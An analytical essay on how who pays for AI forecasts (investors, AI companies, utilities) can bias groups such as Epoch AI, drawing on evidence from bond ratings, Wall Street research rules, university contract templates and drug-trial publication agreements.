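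There is some evidence that SemiAnalysis will still publish bad news. At a conference in 2026, Nvidia's chief executive praised InferenceX, which had ranked his chips highly. Several days later, according to The Information's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, SemiAnalysis published a pessimistic note on Nvidia's Rubin chips. Its founder, Dylan Patel, also said that Nvidia had once briefly barred him from its events over something he published.

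### Do investors' losses keep forecasters honest?

The best argument for investors as clients is that they lose money when a forecast is wrong. Harrow Valley Power could pass the cost of an unnecessary power station to its customers, but a fund that pays too much for Calder's shares bears the loss itself. Investors also have less reason than AI companies to want a particular answer, because they can bet on a fall as well as a rise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave Epoch $200,000 for a benchmark pilot in 2025, runs a hedge fund. ForkLog reported that in May 2026 the fund disclosed large bets against semiconductor companies alongside more investment in AI infrastructure.

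This is an advantage, but it depends on when the investor sells. The fund in the Calder example made its $6 million within about a week, whether or not the industry went on to ship 12 million chips. It only needed to be right about how other investors would react. A convincing forecast that turned out to be wrong could have earned it just as much.

A fund also has a reason to want good news published about shares it already owns. It might commission an honest report on chip demand but press for publication only if the report predicts high demand.

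Fund managers don't bear the whole loss either. Many take a share of profits, often around 20%, but don't repay a share of losses. If a bet is equally likely to gain or lose $100 million, the fund's expected profit before fees is zero, but a manager with a 20% share can expect to earn $10 million on average. Such a manager may prefer a forecaster with bold views to one who is more often right. Investors can withdraw their money after a bad year, which limits this incentive, but the forecaster has already been paid by then.

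Losses can also be a misleading measure of a forecaster's skill, because a fund can be right about AI and still lose money if it borrowed too much or bought too early. A fund that judges forecasters by its returns may drop a good one and keep one who was only lucky. A guest on the Excess Returns podcast said that Aschenbrenner's fund had been unwinding positions through much of July 2026, and cited estimates that its total exposure had exceeded $100 billion. But the same guest thought the chip industry's underlying business looked much healthier than in 1998.

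Even when a forecast is to blame for a client's loss, the forecaster bears little of it. Epoch's terms bar clients from suing over a consultation and cap its liability at the fees paid for it in the previous six months. A fund that paid $20,000 and lost $50 million could recover $20,000 at most. Clients also have "no right to" rely on the work, although Epoch advertises its retainer as a guide to business decisions. Epoch AI's *General Disclaimer of Consulting Services* is milder and warns only against using the work as the sole basis for a decision. Such terms are sensible, because a small nonprofit could hardly accept liability for a hedge fund's trades, but they mean that the main penalty for a bad forecast is losing the client.

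Investors are therefore most useful as a check on forecasts that come due while they still hold the shares, such as next quarter's chip shipments or the opening date of a data centre. They are a weak check on forecasts for 2030, because few funds will wait that long. Epoch could test how well this check works by publishing its private short-range estimates once their dates have passed. It owns the estimates under its standard terms, and the client will already have had early access to them.

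## What bond ratings and brokers' research show about who pays

No experiment has varied who pays for an AI forecast while keeping everything else the same. The closest evidence comes from credit ratings and stockbrokers' research, where payment rules changed and researchers could compare predictions from before and after. In both industries, predictions tended to favour whoever paid for them or might soon bring in business, but charging readers instead caused other problems.

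### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

A credit rating is a forecast of whether a borrower will repay. When a company borrows by issuing bonds, a rating agency gives each bond a grade, with AAA for the safest. Under the issuer-pays model, the company pays for the grade. Under the subscriber-pays (or investor-pays) model, the agency sells its ratings to people who might buy the bonds.

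American rating agencies originally charged investors. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. One reason may have been photocopiers, which let investors share a rating manual that only one of them had bought. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the grades S&P and Moody's gave the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. This removes the effect of anything that changed both agencies' grades, such as a recession. S&P's grades were lower than Moody's while S&P charged investors. After S&P began charging issuers, its grades rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

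In an earlier summary of the work, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) estimated that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. The higher ratings lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. That saved the issuer $51,000 a year, which implies a bond of about $51 million.

S&P raised its grades only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or had lower credit quality. This looks like a response to commercial pressure, because the issuers of those bonds had the most to offer S&P or the most to gain from a better grade.

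But a company that pays an agency may also share more information with it. Samuel Bonsall studied the same switch in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) and found that the more optimistic issuer-paid ratings predicted higher future profits. Issuer-paid agencies also became better and quicker at predicting defaults, relative to investor-paid ones. S&P may therefore have raised some grades because it had learned good news about the borrowers.

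Both explanations could be true. Large or risky borrowers may be the most eager for a good rating, but they may also have the most private information to share. Likewise, an AI company that hires a forecasting group might show it internal data while hoping for a flattering result. The forecast could then become both more accurate and more flattering.

The comparison also depends on a single switch in fees at one agency, S&P. If S&P changed its methods or staff in 1974 for some other reason, the study would wrongly attribute the effect of that change to the new fees.

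### Are subscriber-paid ratings more accurate?

*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's, which issuers pay, with Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay. Moody's changed its ratings less often but was slower to spot companies at risk of default. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking companies from safest to riskiest. Moody's deliberately avoids frequent changes, but Cornaggia and Cornaggia found that it was still slower after allowing for that.

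Comparisons with another subscriber-paid agency, Egan-Jones, give a less tidy picture. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that neither payment model reliably produced more accurate ratings:

| Subscriber-paid agency | Issuer-paid agency | Which was more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid Ratings | Moody's | Rapid Ratings, at ranking risk |
| Egan-Jones | S&P | S&P |
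| Egan-Jones | Fitch | Egan-Jones, or about equal |

Agencies differ in many ways besides who pays them. Rapid Ratings, for example, calculates its scores from companies' accounts, so its advantage over Moody's may come from its method. The 1974 switch is better evidence of bias because it changed who paid the same agency.

Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often than the issuer-paid agencies, but also reversed them more often. Bond traders may accept some false alarms in return for an early warning, but false alarms would be expensive for a pension fund that has to sell any bond below a certain grade. The kind of client can therefore affect which errors a forecaster tolerates, even if nobody wants the forecast to be too high or too low. An AI forecasting group with hedge funds on retainer might revise its estimates after every model release, while a ministry planning a power grid would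 prefer it to wait for firmer evidence.

### How subscribers can influence a rating

The subscriber-pays model limits who can see the ratings, and subscribers often own the rated assets. Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li tested the effect of that ownership in an experiment described in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Graduate business students, acting as rating analysts, received the results of a standard rating model and rated two companies, one safe and one risky. Students who were told that an important client would profit if the company did well gave higher ratings than those who were told that the client had bet against it.

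The bias was smaller when the students believed that most of the company's other investors were sophisticated, perhaps because they expected those investors to notice a bad rating. Professional analysts might resist the bias better than students, or they might have more to lose by resisting it.

Professionals have had the same information, though. In 2013 the SEC found that Egan-Jones had falsely denied knowing whether its subscribers had bet for or against particular securities. In at least three cases, someone had told its founder and main analyst, Sean Egan, about a client's position. According to the SEC's *Egan-Jones and Founder Sean Egan Agree to 18-Month Bars* (2013), the firm also claimed to have rated issuers of asset-backed and government securities since 1995, but it had issued no such ratings before it applied to register. The firm and Egan settled without admitting or denying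 the findings.

An AI forecasting group could ask investors not to disclose their holdings. This would help a little, but a fund that asks three times in a month about a delay at one chip factory has probably revealed its position anyway.

Subscribers may all want ratings to be wrong in the same direction. Insurers and banks often have to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so they benefit when a bond pays a high interest rate and still has a good rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade higher-yielding bonds. A similar problem could arise in AI if a law let companies skip a safeguard whenever a paid forecast stayed below a threshold, because everyone who bought the forecast would then want a low number.

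Hamilton (2011) described an SEC report which found that two of the three officially recognised rating agencies that had mainly charged subscribers were moving towards issuer-paid work. A forecasting group that starts with subscriptions may face the same pressure, because one company will often pay more for a report on itself than many readers together will pay to see it.

To limit dependence on a single client, US rules bar an officially recognised rating agency from rating any client that provided 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous year. The SEC (2022) charged Egan-Jones with breaking that rule. It also found that sales considerations had influenced Egan when he helped to decide another client's rating. The firm paid a $1.7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. An AI auditor funded entirely by equal fees from the six companies in the White House accord would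 get about 17% of its revenue from each, so it would exceed the 10% limit with every client.

Egan-Jones now rates many private loans. Stenlund (2026), in *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*, reports that about 25 analysts issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025, or roughly one every two working days for each analyst. Outsiders usually can't see private ratings or private AI forecasts, so they can't easily check them. A study covered in The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) found that ratings in this market systematically understate risk.

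Despite these complaints, issuers still pay for most bond ratings. Moody's, S&P and Fitch do at least 95% of the business in corporate bond ratings, and all three have charged issuers since the 1970s, according to Penn State. Analysts also still face pressure. The SEC (2022) charged S&P over a 2017 episode in which employees managing a client relationship repeatedly tried to pressure the analysts rating that client's mortgage securities. Reformers have proposed other ways to pay for ratings, but GAO concluded in 2012 that agencies would probably adopt one only if the SEC or Congress told them to.

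### The 2003 settlement with Wall Street banks

Brokers' analysts tell investors whether to buy, hold or sell a company's shares. Investors traditionally got this research as part of the service when they traded through the broker. But many brokers belonged to investment banks, which could earn much larger fees by helping the same company issue shares or buy a rival. The bank might lose that business if its analyst recommended selling the company's shares.

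US regulators alleged that investment bankers had improperly influenced analysts at ten large firms from about mid-1999 to mid-2001 or later. According to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003), the regulators accused three of the firms of issuing fraudulent research. The ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion without admitting or denying the allegations. Two more banks settled in 2004.

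The settlement went well beyond fines:

- The banks had to separate their research and investment banking departments physically and restrict contact between them.
- Senior managers had to set the research budget without input from the bankers and without regard to the revenue they brought in.
- Analysts' pay could not depend on banking revenue, and bankers could not take part in evaluating analysts.
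- Research managers alone could decide to stop covering a company.
- Analysts could not help to win banking business.
- Each bank had to publish its analysts' past ratings and price forecasts.
- For five years, each bank had to offer customers research from at least three independent firms. The ten banks set aside $432.5 million for this.

*Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) describes a study of the settlement's effect by Larocque, Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller. They compared each analyst's recommendation with the median recommendation for the same shares between 1998 and 2009. Before the settlement, analysts were more optimistic about companies that did banking business with their employer. Afterwards this bias fell by as much as 81% at the 12 banks, and it had disappeared by the end of the period. Most of the bias that remained after the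 settlement came from analysts who had worked at the banks before it.

The bias remained strong at other banks, even though new industry-wide rules had also required more separation. Larocque and her colleagues think the investigation and penalties made biased research more costly for the 12 banks. That is plausible, but those banks also had to follow stricter rules, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the rules from the fear of punishment. AI forecasting groups could adopt similar rules, but no regulator would fine them for violations.

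The settlement also changed what analysts told investors. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common.

Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, found that banking conflicts made analysts too optimistic, but that share prices and trading volumes reacted as if investors knew this and discounted the advice. Professional investors do much of the trading, though, so these reactions may not show how ordinary investors treated the advice. A study covered in Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* found that recommendations improved after the settlement for institutions but not for ordinary investors. Most people who read about an AI forecast in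 a newspaper are closer to ordinary investors. They may not know who paid for the forecast, and even if they do, they have little idea how much to adjust for it.

Separating research from banking also removed much of the money that had paid for research. IR Impact's *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior* (2014) says that the search for new income led to more independent research firms, but also to more research paid for by the companies it covered and more expert networks. Some of those networks later supplied the inside information that hedge fund traders were prosecuted for using. Blocking one source of improper influence can push clients and researchers towards another that is harder to see.

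In December 2025 the SEC agreed to drop the special restrictions on the banks, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), and the court approved. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected, especially to losing the requirement that a chaperone attend conversations between analysts and bankers. Robert Cook, who runs FINRA, defended the decision in *Time to Move On*, pointing out that FINRA's 2015 research rule covers the banks and more than 250 other firms.

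Cook also noted that several banks under the settlement had broken the rules in 2014, when their analysts helped them compete for the same share offering. His example shows that the settlement had limits, but not that the newer rule works as well. The evidence of bias at other banks ends in 2009, so it doesn't resolve that question either. FINRA is now considering how to streamline its research rules.

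### Separate payment for research in Europe

From January 2018, a European Union law known as MiFID II required fund managers to pay for research separately from trading, either with their own money or from a dedicated account with a budget. Previously, a fund often paid its broker one commission for research and trading and passed the cost on to its investors, so nobody had to decide what the research was worth. Most large managers used their own money under the new rules, and in 2019 Britain's financial regulator reported that research budgets had fallen by roughly 20 to 30%.

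Fang, Hope and colleagues (2020) compared European companies with American ones and found that fewer analysts covered the European companies after the change. The remaining analysts made more accurate forecasts, and share prices reacted more strongly to their recommendations. Guo and Mota (2021) also found that coverage fell and accuracy rose, partly because inaccurate analysts were more likely to leave. Fang and colleagues found the losses concentrated among companies that mattered less to brokers, but Guo and Mota found them mainly among large companies, which already had plenty of analysts.

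Governments worried most about small companies, because a company that loses its only analyst may struggle to attract investors. Early in 2022 the EU again allowed joint payment for research on companies worth less than €1 billion, and Britain did so for companies worth less than £200 million. Britain extended this to companies of any size in August 2024, subject to safeguards, and the EU did the same in June 2026. Managers can still choose to pay separately.

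Governments made these reversals because they wanted more research and wanted European markets to compete with American ones, so the reversals aren't evidence that the research had become worse. MiFID II is also better evidence about visible prices than about who pays, because fund managers were customers for the research both before and after 2018.

The European experience suggests that clients who see a separate price for AI forecasts will buy fewer of them but may drop the weakest work first. Subjects with few buyers could get less coverage. If every forecast had to attract its own customers, there would probably still be several estimates of AI chip sales, but perhaps none of how AI will affect jobs in a small country.

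### Could a similar test work for AI forecasts?

If paid AI forecasts were too high by a fifth of the usual spread between forecasters, a simple comparison would need about 400 paid and 400 unpaid forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At its 2025 pace, Epoch AI would take about 30 years to produce the 400 paid forecasts, assuming one per commissioned project.

Jiang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing two agencies' grades for the same bond. AI forecasting groups with different clients could forecast the same quantity on the same date. Epoch AI's power forecast for EPRI and RAND's own forecast almost meet this standard, but they are only one pair. A foundation could commission 20 such pairs a year, and forecasts should differ less within each pair than between unrelated forecasts.

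Anyone could check before 2030 whether one group's numbers were consistently higher, just as Jiang and colleagues found their gap without waiting for any bond to default. Finding out which group was right would take longer. Bonsall could reinterpret the gap only because he knew the companies' later profits and defaults. Default is also a clear event, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether AI progress has been "rapid". Short-range forecasts could show much sooner which group was right, but a group that is unbiased about next quarter may still be biased about 2030, where no client can yet prove it wrong.

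## Contract terms on publication, client review and ownership

A contract can prevent a client from influencing a forecast in some ways, but a definition elsewhere in the same contract can cancel the right to publish. AI forecasting groups rarely publish their contracts with clients, but universities have sold research to companies for decades, and many post their standard terms online. Those terms suit forecasters fairly well, because universities also want to be paid without giving up the right to publish.

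Britain's Lambert toolkit, on the UK government's *University and business collaboration agreements* page, includes seven model contracts between one university and one company. Under Agreement 1, the university owns the results and may publish them. Under Agreement 5, for contract research, the company owns the results and the university needs its permission to publish. The government's guidance assumes that the company will normally pay at least the full cost of the work under Agreement 1 and full market rates under Agreement 5, so a company pays more for control over publication. Epoch AI aims to charge as much as consultants do and still owns its consulting work under its standard terms, so it doesn't seem to need to give clients that control to get a market price.

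### Ownership and the right to publish

Under the UK government's *Collaboration Agreement 1* (2018), the "Institution will own the Intellectual Property Rights in the Results", and the company gets a licence to use them. The university's staff may publish "notwithstanding any other provision of this Agreement", so a later confidentiality clause can't take that right away. If Harrow Valley Power, the invented electricity company, signed these terms, it couldn't choose which chapters of its forecast the public sees.

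The University of Texas System checks sponsors' drafts against its *Publication Clause Checklist for Sponsored Research Agreements and Clinical Trial Agreements*, which gives "Sponsor owns these data" as an example of weak wording. A sponsor could argue that owning the data lets it decide what happens to them. The checklist tells staff to add a reference to the right to publish wherever such a sentence appears.

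The UK government's *Model Collaboration Agreement 4A* (2018) can let a company keep results secret, even though it appears to promise publication. It divides ownership of the results between the company and the university, and lets the university publish any of them after giving notice. But it also defines the results a company owns as that company's confidential information, and lets the company block publication of its confidential results if no patent or similar registration can protect them. A forecast of electricity demand can't be patented, so if this contract made Harrow Valley the owner of the chapter on peak demand, the company could keep that chapter secret permanently.

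A client can own the results without being able to block their publication. Interface's *Contract Research Agreement for use with industry* (2025), a template for Scottish universities, gives the company ownership of all the results once it has paid in full, but lets the university publish them after a 30-day review. The company can demand the deletion only of confidential information it gave the university, not of the university's own findings. The university also keeps a permanent licence to use the results in research and teaching. A forecasting group could offer these terms to a client that insists on ownership.

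Terms on publication, review and ownership don't affect which questions the research covers. The Lambert contracts describe the work in a project plan, and both sides have to sign any change to the contract. A client therefore can't quietly drop an awkward question halfway through. But a group also needs the client's agreement to add a question that was left out at the start, unless the contract gives the group a right to add questions at its own expense.

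The Lambert contracts also state that they are the entire agreement, so oral promises by either side have no effect. Under such a clause, a client's verbal promise, like the one OpenAI gave Epoch not to train on FrontierMath, would probably not bind the client unless the group got it written into the contract.

### Accuracy, confidentiality and veto

"Client review" can mean three different powers:

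| Kind of review | What the client can do | Example from Harrow Valley | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Point out possible mistakes | "Training runs are lengthening faster than you assume" | The group |
| Confidentiality | Have its secrets removed | "Take out our customers' names" | The client, within the contract's definition |
| Veto | Stop publication for any reason | "Leave out the chapter on distant sites" | The client |

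University templates mostly allow sponsors only a limited review before publication. A template from MeHI (2022), a Massachusetts agency for digital health, gives the sponsor 30 days to check for patentable inventions and accidental disclosure of its confidential information. The university is then free to publish, and the clause gives the sponsor no grounds to demand changes to conclusions it dislikes.

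A veto is usually easy to recognise. The Texas checklist tells staff to look for phrases such as "prior written consent" and to replace "approve" with "review". The University of Michigan's *Guide and Term Sheet for Negotiating with ORSP* calls its policy "Review, Not Approve". UIDP, an association of universities and companies, says that companies want to protect secrets they have shared and to file patents before an article appears. A company with only these concerns doesn't need a veto, and UIDP considers a delay generally sufficient for the patents.

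The templates cover accuracy much less, perhaps because universities leave that to academic journals. Forecasters need their own rule because a client can change a headline figure by raising one true fact and withholding another. The contract could require the client to comment in writing, leave every decision to the group, and let the group publish any comment that changed a main result. The client could still choose which mistakes to mention, but readers would see in which direction its comments had moved the forecast.

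The length of review matters because a client can use it to delay publication. Harvard Medical School's *Agreement Terms Quick Guide* (2024) allows 30 days for review and at most another 30 for patent filings. Interface's template allows 30 days and then another 90. The Lambert guidance mentions delays of one to 12 months, or possibly more. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete kept doubling at the rate METR reports, it would grow by almost 50% during Harvard's 60 days and about tenfold in a year.

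A forecasting group can usually strike out the extra time, because it has nothing to patent. The Lambert guidance says that no delay is justified for work that needs no registration, and gives copyright in computer programs as an example. That would leave 30 days under either the Harvard or the Interface terms.

The contract should also specify what happens if the client doesn't reply. Under Interface's template, the university may publish if 30 days pass without an objection. Under FrontierMath's terms, by contrast, Epoch couldn't name OpenAI until OpenAI answered.

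### Confidential information and redaction statements

A client that can declare anything confidential can in effect veto publication. Michigan prevents this by requiring sponsors to mark confidential information, protecting it for only five years, and refusing to treat research results as confidential. Under MeHI's template, information from the sponsor counts as confidential only if the university has agreed in writing, which also lets the university decide what to accept. A forecasting group could use this term to turn down data that would restrict it later.

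The Texas checklist has an example of weak wording, a clause that covers confidential information "disclosed to or developed by Institution". The words "disclosed to" protect Harrow Valley's list of customers, but "developed by" makes the whole forecast confidential, because the group developed it under the contract.

Even a narrow definition allows some deletions, and readers need to know whether they matter. A redaction statement is a short notice in a published report that describes what the group removed at the client's request and whether the deletions affected the conclusions. "This report omits some confidential information" isn't good enough, because the missing material could be a customer's name or a fact that would halve the forecast. Harrow Valley's report could instead carry this statement:

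> Harrow Valley Power asked for five deletions. The group made four, all names of data-centre developers, and refused the fifth. The deletions do not affect any forecast or the evidence for it.

The statement is harder to write when a deletion does matter. Suppose Harrow Valley's files show that a third of the applications for grid connections are duplicates, and the company won't let the group publish this. The group can either use the fact in its calculation and warn readers that they can't check one step, or leave it out and warn that the published figure is higher than the group's own estimate. The first is normally better, because newspapers will quote the figure without the warning.

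The client may object that either warning gives away part of the secret, so before the group sees any confidential data, it should secure the right to make the statement. OpenAI accepted such a term in its agreement with Apollo, which lets Apollo explain how removals affect its conclusions. The group should also say so when it has deleted nothing. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether nothing is missing or the group just didn't mention it, which was a problem with METR's pilot.

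### Naming the sponsor and using the group's name

Disclosing the sponsor lets readers allow for any influence it had, though it doesn't prevent that influence. eCampusOntario's *OCIP Research and Collaboration Agreement* (2023), a Canadian template, provides that "Company's support of the Project will be acknowledged in all such publications." Interface's template requires acknowledgement only "where appropriate to do so", so the parties could disagree about when it is appropriate.

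Even the Canadian wording on naming the client applies only to published work, so it has no effect if the client blocks a report. Michigan avoids this problem by keeping the right to disclose that an agreement exists and who the sponsor is. Agreement 1 also has an optional term that lets the university state in its annual report how much it received. If all its contracts had that term, Epoch could publish its income from each client, and outsiders wouldn't have to estimate the total from tax returns.

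Clients can also use a group's name to lend weight to their own version of the results. Agreement 1 forbids either side from using the other's name in a press release or advertisement without written consent. Since the ban applies to both sides, the group should check that it can still name its sponsor. Michigan has the same ban but keeps its right to name the sponsor "as a matter of fact".

Interface's template instead requires the company to acknowledge the university's involvement in all its publicity about the project. This wording would give a forecasting group little protection unless another clause required the group's consent, because the client could attach the group's name to a summary it had never read. Epoch AI's consulting terms avoid this problem by requiring Epoch's written permission.

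Interface's template has one useful protection against misleading summaries. The company and the university must each send the other their proposed publications 30 days in advance. The university can only demand the removal of its confidential information, so it couldn't make Harrow Valley restore the bottom half of a range. But it would have a month to prepare its own summary.

### Termination and payment

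A client that receives progress reports can see where a forecast is heading and may threaten to cancel. Interface's template gives researchers strong protection against this. To leave, the client needs a reason such as a serious breach of contract or the loss of the lead researcher with no acceptable successor, and simply changing its mind is not enough.

Agreement 1 has a weaker option that lets the company leave "at any time" with about three months' notice, though other terms discourage this. The company must pay for the work done so far and for any costs the university can't cancel. If its money was meant to cover staff hired for the project, it must also keep paying them until their contracts or the project would have ended. Most importantly, the university keeps its right to publish, so even if Harrow Valley ended the work, the analysts could still publish what they had already found.

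Harvard wants the right to end a contract without cause and to keep money it has properly spent. A group with that right can end the contract if a client keeps pressing for changes, although a group without savings may not dare to.

The payment schedule can give a client power over a draft even when the client has no formal right to change it. Harvard's guide rules out payment that depends on the sponsor accepting the work, and advises against a large payment near the end. For example, a group might charge $100,000 for a report that costs $70,000 to produce. If the client holds back 40% until it accepts the report, the group has received $10,000 less than it spent when it sends the draft. If the client holds back only 10%, the group has already covered its costs and can dispute requested changes without risking a loss.

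The Lambert contracts leave the payment schedule blank, and the guidance lists "success fees" among the possibilities. A success fee makes sense for a university developing a new battery, but it would be about the worst term for a forecast, since the client would decide what counted as success. Ownership terms can help researchers get paid. Under Interface's template, the company doesn't own the results until it has paid the full price, which gives it a reason not to withhold the last instalment.

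Good payment terms protect only the current project, and no template removes the pressure to win the next one.

### Publication rights in drug trials

Drug companies often pay university doctors to test their products, and the plan for a trial, called a protocol, may include an agreement on who can publish the results. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, studied protocols of randomised trials that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Companies had sponsored or supported 647 of the trials, and 456 of those protocols mentioned a publication agreement:

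| Terms in the protocol | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The company could block, or at least review, any publication | 393 | 86% |
| The company could not constrain publication | 39 | 9% |
| The terms were in a separate document | 24 | 5% |

The 86% includes both vetoes and rights of review. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count the two separately, but many protocols were too ambiguous for that. The ambiguity matters because a researcher who can't tell from the wording whether the sponsor has a veto may behave as if it does. Kasenda and colleagues also cite an earlier Danish study of 88 protocols, in which the sponsor could have prevented publication in half of the trials.

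Readers of the published articles learned little about these terms. Of the 393 trials in the first row, 240 led to a journal article:

- 177 articles didn't mention the agreement.
- 45 reported that the company could block or review publication.
- 18 suggested that the company had no such power.

More than a quarter of the articles that described the terms made the researchers sound freer than the protocol allowed. A forecasting group could avoid this by publishing the contract clause with each commissioned report instead of describing its independence in general terms.

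The study can't show how often companies used their powers, because Kasenda and colleagues didn't ask the researchers and saw only the protocols, not the full contracts. Researchers published 61% of the trials that gave the company a right to review or block publication, and 72% of those without such a right. The second group had only 39 trials, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The protocols are also more than 20 years old, and journals have since demanded more disclosure.

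In a 2004 survey, about 85% of the 107 US medical schools that took part said they would refuse to let a sponsor revise an article or decide whether to publish it. The other 15% would have allowed it, so a sponsor that wanted a veto could still look for a willing school. AI companies could likewise look for a forecasting group that would accept such terms.

Companies could also influence papers in a way that no publication clause covers. In 260 of the 388 articles that Kasenda and colleagues found, at least one author worked for the company, and an author can shape a paper from the first draft, before any formal review. A client could have the same influence on a report it writes jointly with a forecasting group, however strict the group's review clause is.

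### How selective release moves the average

A client with a veto can mislead the public without changing a single number. Imagine that utilities commission 100 forecasts of how many gigawatts a country's AI data centres will need in 2030. The analysts are all honest, and their estimates follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. If the utilities release only the forecasts above 20, the average that the public sees is:

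20 + 5 × 0.798 = 23.99, or about 24 gigawatts

The figure of 0.798 comes from the formula for a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with one side cut off:

average of released forecasts = μ + σ × φ(a) ÷ (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − μ) ÷ σ

In this formula, μ is the mean of all the forecasts, σ is their standard deviation and c is the cut-off below which clients withhold a forecast. The value a is the distance from the mean to the cut-off in standard deviations. φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of a. With a cut-off of 20, a is zero, φ(a) is 0.399 and half of the area lies above the cut-off, so the fraction is 0.399 ÷ 0.5 = 0.798.

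| Clients release forecasts above | Share released | Public average |
|---|---|---|
| 15 gigawatts | 84% | 21.4 gigawatts |
| 20 gigawatts | 50% | 24.0 gigawatts |
| 25 gigawatts | 16% | 27.6 gigawatts |
| 30 gigawatts | 2% | 31.9 gigawatts |

Selective release also makes the forecasters appear to agree more than they do. With the cut-off at 20, the released forecasts have a standard deviation of about 3, compared with 5 for all the forecasts. A thousand commissions would give the public 500 forecasts, but their average would still be about 24, so a careful reader who averaged them would only become more confident in the wrong number.

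The effect is smaller if only some clients have a veto. If half of the 100 contracts guarantee publication and the other half let the client suppress anything below 20, the public sees about 75 forecasts, averaging 21.3.

A duty to announce every commission at its start would let readers see how many forecasts went unpublished. If readers knew that utilities had ordered 100 forecasts and released 50, they could at least ask about the rest. They could also estimate the average of all 100 if they assumed that the clients withheld the lowest half and that the forecasts followed a bell curve. The lowest published forecast, about 20, would then be just above the median, which equals the mean in a bell curve. Without the announcements, the 50 published forecasts would look like a complete set with an average of 24.

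Announcements would put some pressure on individual clients too. Once readers know that Harrow Valley releases only high numbers, they can guess that an announced report that was never published had a low one. In the example, the withheld forecasts average 16, so the company might do better to publish a forecast of 19 than to let people assume 16. Some reports will be missing for other reasons, such as an analyst leaving or information that really is confidential, so the group should give the reason when a report misses its deadline.

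Kasenda and colleagues found no full journal article for 259 of the 647 trials, or 40%. They could count these missing trials only because the ethics committees had a record of each trial from before it began, since a search of the journals alone would have found just the other 388.

A British government contract template already contains most of the terms a forecasting group would need. Public Health England, then the national public health agency, wrote it for fast-track testing of treatments for Ebola and Zika. The company developing the treatment owns the results, but they aren't confidential. The researchers may tell health bodies around the world that the work is under way, who the developer is and when they expect to finish. They may also publish "poor" or "negative" results. A forecasting group would have to make these disclosures mandatory, because if they are optional it will be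 tempted to stay silent to please its best clients.

Clients will sometimes have a fair objection to being named straight away. A hedge fund's question may reveal what it plans to buy, and a utility may not want developers to know that it is considering a new power station. The group could announce the subject and the type of client at the start and add the name later. For retainer clients, who may send several questions a week, it could publish a monthly count of questions.

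A client could still get round the duty by booking a call with an analyst, asking roughly what a full study would find, and commissioning it only if the answer was high. Every study the group announced would come out on time, but their average result would still be too high. To prevent this, the group would have to also count the calls, or refuse to guess a study's result before it is commissioned.

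## Rules inside the organisation that separate income from conclusions

A good contract can stop Harrow Valley Power from suppressing a forecast, but the group needs its own rules for deciding which jobs to take and for handling analysts who hope to work for the client next. Epoch AI and METR have published several such rules, mostly about whose money they accept and much less about who deals with the people paying.

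### Epoch AI's six questions about a client

Epoch AI asks itself six questions when it chooses whom to work with:

1. Does the partner make decisions that matter for the course of AI?
2. Will the project help Epoch understand AI better?
3. Will the work come out publicly?
4. Will Epoch have full editorial independence over whatever it can publish?
5. Can Epoch learn from the partner?
6. Is it a good deal, at a price no lower than a consultant's?

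These are preferences, and Epoch doesn't say which of them a project must meet. The first favours clients with a stake in the answer, because the organisations that make some of the biggest decisions about AI, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also have some of the most to gain from a flattering result. This preference is sensible for a group that wants to inform decisions, but it doesn't limit a client's influence.

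The third and fourth questions matter more for independence. Epoch allows exceptions to public release, such as sensitive government work, and says it looks for acceptable compromises. The exceptions seem to extend beyond government work. Epoch's client list includes consultations for the hedge fund Bridgewater, the EU AI Office and the UK's science department, with no public report named for any of the three.

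Editorial independence over publishable work also does little to protect a private memo. If a fund pressed an analyst to soften a warning about chip demand in such a memo, the fourth question as written wouldn't apply. Epoch does say more generally that it wants to be free to say what it believes, whoever is paying.

Whoever at Epoch answers the six questions presumably worries about the budget too, so a doubtful client will look more acceptable when money is short. Epoch could let outsiders check for this by publishing how many proposals it turned down each year and which question each one failed. If the number stayed at zero, the questions probably wouldn't be filtering anything out.

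### What readers can learn from a client list

Epoch names every donor of $70,000 or more, usually with the amount. For paid work, it lists the client, the year and a brief description of the subject, though it may omit engagements under $30,000. It also promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. Critics had attacked it on this issue over FrontierMath.

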